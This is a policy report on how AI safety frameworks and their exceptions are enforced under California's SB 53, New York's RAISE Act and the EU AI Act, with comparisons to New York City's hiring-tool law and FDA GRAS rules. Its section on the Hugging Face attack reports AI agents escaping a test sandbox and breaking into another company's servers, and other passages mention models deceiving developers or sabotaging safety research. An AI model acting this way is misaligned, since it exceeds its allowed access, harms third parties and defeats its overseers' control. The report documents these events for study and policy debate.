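Developers defend these exceptions by arguing that early commitments can be wrong and that strict ones can let less careful rivals get ahead.

Anthropic's history supports the first argument. Its 2023 policy required evaluations every three months, which the company found forced staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The policy also required a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the danger level, but nobody could measure such a margin with confidence. Keeping these rules would have produced paperwork but little safety. Anthropic extended the evaluation interval to six months in October 2024, after completing one round three days late.

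These examples mostly concern how to measure danger, and they do not show that it was a mistake to promise a pause if safeguards were inadequate. If the early rules were just inaccurate, one would expect some corrections to tighten them and others to loosen them. Anthropic's changelog contains both kinds, including new thresholds in 2024 and 2025. But the company has mostly added reports, reviews and explanations, while relaxing the rules that could have forced it to stop. A required notice period before an amendment took effect would let a developer correct its mistakes without changing the rules for the model it was about to release.

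The argument about rivals depends on more assumptions. The rival must be close behind, less careful, and willing to keep going when the careful company stops, and the pause must last long enough to change who leads. Amodei's remark that the leading US companies are only months apart supports the assumption that rivals are close, but Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a company can pause briefly without losing its position, even in a close race. The argument is stronger when the pause is open-ended, since such a pause could last for years if a safety problem proved hard to solve.

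Even then, the argument supports a narrower exception than the one Anthropic adopted. The company could have kept its promise and added a clause allowing it to suspend the promise, with public notice and board approval, once a careless rival was demonstrably close. OpenAI's clause has roughly this form, though it applies to the level of safeguards and does not require board approval. Anthropic might answer that it does not know enough about its rivals to tell when to use such a clause. But the same ignorance would also prevent its current commitments from applying, so it would be less cautious under them than under the clause.

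Every developer can also make this argument. If each company believes it is more careful than the others, each has a reason to continue, even if all of them sincerely want everyone to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, especially as Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

Anthropic partly agrees. Its policy says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit the speed of AI development. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might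 then build it first. But a law that bound all US developers would remove much of the reason for the exceptions they base on each other's conduct.

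## Can anyone hold a developer to its own framework?

California's attorney general can sue a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework, and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and in the EU the AI Office supervises the developers of the most capable models. But California does not restrict the exceptions that a developer may write into its framework, so a developer that uses one is still following the framework. No court has yet ruled publicly on what a framework's wording requires. In the first public dispute, in February 2026, OpenAI was accused of leaving out safeguards, and replied that its framework had never required them.

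### What California requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which makes following the framework a legal duty rather than a voluntary promise.

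The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. Outsiders can then compare the summary with the framework. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why.

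A separate rule forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That defence covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might not be liable for what it said but still owe a penalty for not complying.

According to AGORA's full text of *California SB 53* (2025), only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a watchdog group or a competitor can only complain. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the $1 million maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 53 does not say what counts as a single violation, so it is unclear whether releasing a model without a required safeguard is one violation or a new one each day.

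### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. The company wrote in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but applied the associated safeguards as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework requires protections at this level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put these protections in place before the release, and argued that omitting them violated SB 53.

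OpenAI said the missing safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, basing that finding on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant.

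Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that a company should clarify an unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy. A model that can find security flaws but soon loses track of a long task has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework, and a sensible condition does not help OpenAI if the framework did not contain it. If the safety report added the condition, and the change was material, OpenAI also had to publish a modified framework with a justification.

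OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties differently. It could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model was High. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on the indirect tests and concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. The second conclusion may well be right, but unlike the first, it spared OpenAI further work.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No SB 53 case over the release has become public.

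If the attorney general sued, the state would probably have to prove that OpenAI broke its framework, although OpenAI holds most of the evidence about the model's autonomy. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof in lawsuits over retaliation against whistleblowers. For example, once an employee shows that a safety report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The act has no similar provision for frameworks. It also has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework, whereas courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it.

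### When the exception is part of the framework

The two sides in the Codex dispute disagreed about whether an exception existed. An exception that clearly exists is a harder problem for the attorney general. If OpenAI weakened its filters against biological weapons under its exception for rivals' models, and met that exception's conditions, it would comply with SB 53.

The conditions would still be enforceable. The attorney general could sue if OpenAI had never confirmed that the rival lacked safeguards, or had made the change without publicly acknowledging it. But a clause that depends only on the company's judgement gives a court little to examine. For example, a court could check that the right executives at Anthropic had judged that a model's benefits justified its risks, and that the company had published their reasons, but it would have no standard for deciding whether the executives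 were wrong.

SB 53 therefore exposes a company to more legal risk if its promises are precise than if they are vague. A developer that commits to a particular test before every release can be fined for skipping it. It is almost impossible to prove a violation by a developer that says it "may utilize" its thresholds, as xAI did in 2025, although the attorney general could argue that a list of options does not meet the law's requirement to describe the company's approach.

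SB 53 limits exceptions indirectly, through its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, if it involves weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes by an AI acting without human oversight, or a loss of control. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm. A company can't satisfy SB 53 with a framework that ignores every disaster below that threshold, which may be one reason OpenAI added a second document in May 2026.

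The definition also excludes risk from information that the public can already get elsewhere, unless the source is another foundation model, the general kind of AI model behind chatbots. A developer can therefore exclude a risk because the information is in a textbook, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it. This conflicts with the reasoning behind OpenAI's exception for rivals, but does not forbid the exception. OpenAI must address the risk in its framework, and may do so by explaining when it will lower its safeguards.

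A developer can also change its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, but sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish its explanation a few weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the company had to follow the version on its website until it posted a new one, but the act does not settle this.

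California chose this approach deliberately. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, but gives government the means to verify their claims. Detailed rules written too early could lock in practices that don't work, which is a fair concern given how quickly Anthropic's first testing rules became outdated. The report lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make, and these exceptions would be much easier to police if the state required more detail.

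### New York and the EU

According to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought it closer to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

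New York's power to make rules could matter more than its fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services receives broad power to make rules as well as enforce them. The department might specify what a framework must contain, or require evidence before a developer relies on an exception. The act's wording, and probably the courts, will determine how far it can go.

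Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", meaning one of the most capable models, must assess and reduce that risk whether or not it has a framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, follow it, give the AI Office the full text, and record how and why it makes any changes. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

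The code also comes closest to limiting exceptions. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, so a framework that let it proceed with unacceptable risks would contradict the code. The developer still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which leaves it much of the discretion it has elsewhere, but the AI Office can object that the criteria are too weak to meet the duty in the Act. In California, SB 53 contains no such duty for the attorney general to enforce if the company's framework permits what it did.

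| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Code voluntary; AI Office can enforce the Act's duties since August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Framework and a report on each new model, with possible redactions | Framework, with incident reports going to the state | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk |
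| Must the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Limit on exceptions | None stated | Could depend on future rules | Risks must be acceptable, under criteria the developer proposes |

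### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, OpenAI said the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The attack exposed a gap in SB 53 and started a second dispute about OpenAI's framework.

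The gap was in the duty to report incidents, which the state did not consider the attack serious enough to trigger, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but must report other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking into another company's servers may meet none of these tests.

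The duty to follow the framework applies whether or not an incident is reportable. Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who both thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. If so, OpenAI had a duty to halt development. Whether the models reached the threshold is open to dispute, because it refers to many well-protected systems and Hugging Face was one target. OpenAI decides when a model is Critical, so a court might review only whether the company followed its procedure for deciding.

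#### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing its models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

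The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. Those older laws may suit the state better because it wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides for a capped penalty after a violation. The older laws also make the exceptions less useful to OpenAI. The state says OpenAI misled people by promising strict controls and constant oversight during testing, so the court will have to consider what those promises led people to believe. A clause in the framework that permitted weaker controls would not necessarily settle that question.

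The allegations are unproven. According to *California v. OpenAI*, a blog post by the compliance company Digital Compliance Bureau, OpenAI maintains that it published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The two sides also disagree about access to evidence. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If a state with subpoena power struggles to find out what happened, a watchdog group that reads safety reports will miss a great deal.

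#### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as getting past another company's security and exposing its confidential data. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin adds that OpenAI was rewriting its own safety rules because of the attack.

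OpenAI's proposal would put a specific duty in the law, so developers could not write their own exceptions to it. However, the proposal defines an incident narrowly, and OpenAI would gain if its competitors had to do monitoring that it now needs to do anyway. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

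### Checking from outside

The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with the safety report for one model. Anyone can repeat this comparison, but it works only for safeguards that a company would mention if it had them. A report may omit safeguards that exist or describe at length ones that don't work. The comparison was productive in the Codex case because OpenAI confirmed that it had considered the safeguards unnecessary.

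Outside evaluators with more access have mostly studied questions other than whether developers follow their frameworks. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, but it looked at how the agents behaved and why, which does not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its framework. According to CyberScoop, METR has also told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This helps show how strong the safeguards are, but a developer that relies on them still complies if its framework requires nothing better.

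An audit could test compliance directly. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that California has since adopted standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, which the governor's office called the first in the country. An auditor could read the internal records behind a decision such as OpenAI's finding on autonomy. But the auditor could only apply the framework as written, and would have to pass a company that had properly used a bad exception.

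For now, California depends heavily on what developers send it. Each large developer must give the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but without naming the companies.

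Employees who work on these risks may be the attorney general's best source, because they can see when a developer breaks a commitment, even if no safety report mentions it. SB 53 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the act, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. It protects a warning that the framework is too weak only if the employee reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

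## What has happened under other rules that let companies judge whether they are covered?

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have decided for themselves whether the city's law on automated hiring tools covers them. Researchers looked for the bias audits the law requires at 391 employers and found them at 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to record or report that conclusion. US food companies have similarly been allowed for decades to conclude that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" and sell it without telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In August 2026, the FDA proposed requiring them to report such conclusions.

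### The test in New York's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law applies only to tools used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", according to American Legal Publishing's copy of the city code.

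That phrase could cover almost any score that a recruiter takes seriously. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined it more narrowly in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, which took effect in July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the rule covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. CDT (2022) had objected that even the first draft of the rule was narrower than the statute.

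Suppose an employer bases half of each decision on a résumé score and half on an interview. The score does not outweigh the interview, so the tool is exempt. If the score counted for 51%, the tool would need an audit, though candidates would hardly notice the difference. Many employers probably never set exact weights, so whether the tool is exempt depends on how recruiters use the score, which outsiders can't see.

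The federal "principal basis" test is arguably wider than New York's, since it might cover a decision that weighs a score and an interview equally. New York's test depends on how each employer uses the software, whereas Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act depends on the seller's intended purpose. Two employers in New York could therefore use the same software and only one might need an audit.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

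For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, leading internship providers, and some employers they knew from a pilot search. They removed businesses far from New York and chose 391 of the rest at random. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

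After checking what the students had found and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample provides little evidence about shops or restaurants, because it consists mostly of employers that hire graduates. Even for graduate employers, 5% may be too high, because the researchers included the pilot's employers in the pool, and the pilot had already found audits from 14 employers.

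Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation, because they don't know whether the rule applies. They reject the conclusion that 95% of employers ignored the law, and list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might not know about the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit that it has chosen not to publish. It might also have sent its notice by email or post, or put the documents somewhere the students did not find them.

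Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, but a student looking at an employer's website could not tell which applied. An employer that never uses automated scoring has done nothing wrong, while one that hides the audit of a covered tool has clearly broken the law. The researchers could therefore count employers that showed they complied but could not calculate a rate of violations.

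Twenty-six employers replied to the emails, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. They may have used no such software, or used it but given its scores too little weight for the law to cover them. Another employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. If that was common, the law changed some employers' behaviour without producing any audits.

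A few employers published reasons that were clearly inadequate. They told job seekers that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but a tool is also covered if its score outweighs every other factor. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. Employers can therefore also err towards caution, so even the number of published audits is not a reliable count of covered tools.

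#### Mostly good results

The published audits contain 386 "impact ratios". An auditor calculates each one by dividing a tool's selection rate for one group by its rate for the group it selects most often. American employers and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 were below 0.8.

The tools may be that fair, but Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with bad results kept them private. In a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, although it might have stopped using the tool. The auditors were giving impressions rather than measuring the market, but they are well placed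 to know which results their clients withheld.

Employers have a good reason to withhold a bad result. Local Law 144 does not forbid biased tools, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate sue under other laws. The maximum penalty for hiding it would be $547,500 a year if the city counted one violation a day, and a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer could also decide, after seeing a bad result, that recruiters had never given the score enough weight for the law to apply, and it would not have to tell anyone it had changed its position.

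### How the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, which was difficult because candidates often can't tell that an employer has used a covered tool. The auditors also made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. According to a blog post by an IT services company, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, DCWP received two complaints in two years.

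DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors and whether the results were properly posted.

This comparison shows that DCWP missed a lot, but not how many employers wrongly considered themselves exempt. The city had taken the 32 names from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed companies with published bias audits, so nearly all of these companies had presumably accepted that the law covered them. The Comptroller's staff did search federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that might be covered, and DCWP could do the same. But nobody has examined how a sample of employers without an audit use their hiring software.

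DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and receives almost none will have little evidence either way. The second is more reasonable, because checking whether a score outweighs an interview could take days at each employer, and DCWP has many other laws to enforce.

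The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which could show how much recruiters rely on a score. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a way to find violations without them. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

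Enforcement may become stricter. DCWP has more money, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm says automated decisions are one of the department's priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools.

Local Law 144 is a close precedent for the newer AI rules, because it also depends on how much a tool influences a human decision and lets an interested party judge that influence. The main difference is that a New York employer's decision that its tool is exempt leaves no public record, whereas US agencies labelled their 110 determinations, so researchers could count them. The city's experience also doesn't show whether anyone missed out on a job because of a wrong decision. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased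 discrimination.

### How a food company makes its own exemption

A company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell food containing a new additive in the United States. But the law does not count a substance as a food additive if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe for its intended use. The company can decide for itself that an ingredient meets this test, which is called a GRAS ("generally recognised as safe") conclusion.

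Suppose a company wants to put a plant extract in an energy drink. If it concludes that experts generally recognise the extract as safe in that kind of drink, it can start selling without approval. Telling the FDA about the conclusion is voluntary, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains. The conclusion applies only to the intended use, so it would not automatically let the company add the extract to baby food. If the conclusion is wrong, the extract is an unapproved additive and the company is selling it illegally, but the FDA may not know the extract is in the drink.

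This works much like a determination under the AI rules. The legal test is stricter in one respect, because experts in general must share the company's confidence in the extract. The disclosure rules are weaker than those for US agencies and EU companies.

### What the FDA does not know

The FDA's files contain only what companies chose to submit, so nobody can use them to make a full count of undisclosed GRAS conclusions. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2010 that voluntary notification left the FDA and the public with persistent gaps in their information, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In 2026, the FDA gave much the same reason for changing the system, saying that it lacks comprehensive safety information.

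The FDA also says that some companies' conclusions rest on inadequate analyses, and that some products stayed on the market after the FDA stopped evaluating notices about them. The FDA can stop an evaluation at the company's request, for example when the company can't answer its questions. Under the current rules, the company can then withdraw its notice and rely on its own conclusion.

It is hard to know whether undisclosed conclusions are worse than those the FDA has seen. A company with weak evidence has more reason to avoid the FDA, which suggests they are worse. But a company might skip the notice because its ingredient is so familiar that a review seems pointless. The FDA would need to examine a sample of the undisclosed conclusions to find out.

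Conflicts of interest are also a concern. A company can choose and pay the experts who assess its ingredient, and an expert who often disagrees with clients may not get much more work. This pressure may lead to inadequate analyses, but they could also come from carelessness or inexperience. New York tries to deal with the same problem by requiring an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result. This doesn't help with exemptions, because an employer hires the auditor only after accepting that the law applies. AI determinations often involve no outside expert, so the interests of the agency or company itself matter more than a reviewer's fees.

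### The case for letting companies decide

The main argument for the current system is that companies can introduce new ingredients without waiting for the government. Haynes Boone describes this as flexibility to bring in "innovative and novel" substances. Many GRAS conclusions may well concern harmless ingredients, and a long approval process for these would delay the product without protecting anyone. The EU's exemption for harmless AI systems rests on similar reasoning.

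Another argument against mandatory notices is the FDA's limited capacity. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* notes that for a long time the agency itself thought they would require too many resources. Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* still lists the FDA's capacity and its legal authority to require notices as open questions.

I think the FDA's limited capacity is a convincing argument against requiring it to approve every ingredient, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report them. The FDA would benefit from having a list even if it didn't read every notice closely. For instance, if doctors began to see liver damage in people who drank a certain energy drink, the agency could look up who else was using the same extract.

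### The 2026 proposal

In March 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore ending the system that lets companies introduce ingredients without notifying anyone. The resulting proposal went to OMB for review that December, according to JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?*.

The proposal, which the FDA published on August 11, 2026, would make notification mandatory for ingredients in human and animal food and for substances that touch food, such as packaging, with seven exceptions. But companies would still make the first decision themselves. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* points out that they could start selling an ingredient before notifying the FDA and continue during its review. NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026) contrasts the proposal with Kennedy's earlier call to eliminate companies' own conclusions.

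The FDA may have chosen the milder option for legal reasons. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* quotes the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, saying that the rule closes an information gap while "respecting the limitation to our authority". Some commentators think the FDA needs a new law even to require a notice, and Arnall Golden Gregory expects a serious court challenge. Members of Congress have also introduced reform bills.

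For ingredients already on the market, companies could use a simpler form that does not initially require the supporting safety data. These forms would produce the first broad list of conclusions that companies had kept to themselves, apart from those covered by the exceptions. The list would not show how many conclusions were wrong or whether the ingredients had made anyone ill, because the FDA would still have to request and assess the evidence. The EU's register of exempt AI systems will have the same limitation.

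The public can comment on the FDA's proposal until December 9, 2026. According to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*, the final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply. Even if the FDA published the final rule in January 2027, the duty to notify would not fully apply until about September 2028.

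## Who else could decide, and what would that cost?

For the largest AI models, the European Commission makes the final decision on which rules apply. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the strictest category, but it must follow the strict rules until the Commission agrees. In emergencies, national authorities in the EU can permit the use of a high-risk system before its assessment is finished. South Korea lets companies classify their own systems and ask a ministry to confirm the result. Outside review requires staff, and some reviews delay useful tools. Auditing a random tenth of exemption claims costs far less but misses most wrong claims, so it deters companies only if the penalty is several times what a wrong claim saves them.

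### The Commission and the largest models

The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that has them counts as posing systemic risk. The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53.

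Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.4 × 10^25 operations and expects it to be about as good as the leading models of a year earlier. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, or risk a fine, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers reserve computing capacity in advance, so under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) they should estimate the total operations before the main training run begins.

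The company can contest the classification in the same notification, so it may have to make its case before the model exists. The Commission therefore accepts forecasts of benchmark scores as well as actual results. It also strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture, size and training data.

The company has to supply the evidence, and the Commission considers whether that evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. If the company can't demonstrate that its model poses no systemic risk, the Commission must reject its arguments. Evenly balanced evidence would so leave the model in the category, as it would under the stronger of the two burdens that courts use. Our company has a reasonable case, because its model is only slightly over the threshold and well behind the leaders. But it could not argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because in the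 Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. The Commission must give reasons for its decision whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

#### What a refusal changes

A refusal confirms that the model poses systemic risk. Article 55 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act requires the company to test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. The company must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other attacks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and contesting the classification does not suspend them.

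Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. A slow decision burdens the company, which has to keep complying while it waits. If the company decides for itself, the public bears the risk until somebody checks.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the Commission informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if the original information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

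The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 does not offer this reassessment to a company whose arguments the Commission has rejected, although that company could go to the EU's courts.

#### Has anyone used it?

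No decision on a developer's arguments appears to be public. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish the arguments it accepts. If a rebuttal succeeds, the only public sign might be the model's absence from the list.

The procedure is also new. Developers have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce that duty until August 2026. On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

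The Commission may soon have many more cases. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The threshold dates from 2023, while the definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the best models improve. As computing power gets cheaper, more developers will cross the threshold with models far less capable than the best ones, and they will have good grounds to object.

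The Commission could handle those objections one at a time or raise the threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged it to update the threshold, but as of April it had not committed to doing so. A change would also take time, because the European Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and repeatedly confirming that a model is only average would be a poor use of their time.

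### Permission in an emergency

A provider must normally complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, to establish whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this assessment itself for most uses listed in Annex III, but some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside body to assess them.

Under the rules on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 46* page, a national market surveillance authority can allow a particular system onto its country's market before the assessment is finished. The authority must have exceptional reasons to do with public security or with protecting life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The European Commission's *Recital 130* page explains that making new technology available quickly may be crucial in such cases. If a region floods, for example, the authority could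 permit software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The permission is temporary, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

The authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider does not have to prove this through the usual procedure, but the safeguards still apply. A US agency's Chief AI Officer, by contrast, can waive the safeguard itself. The condition protects the public, but the authority has to reach in days a conclusion that might ordinarily take months, and it will probably have to rely on what the provider tells it.

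After granting a permission, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, and the permission stands if none of them objects within 15 days. If one does, the Commission consults the country and the company, then decides whether the permission is justified. If the Commission finds that it isn't, the authority must withdraw it.

#### The urgent route for police

Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission for an urgent and exceptional public security reason, or when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request permission during or after use, without undue delay. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all the results.

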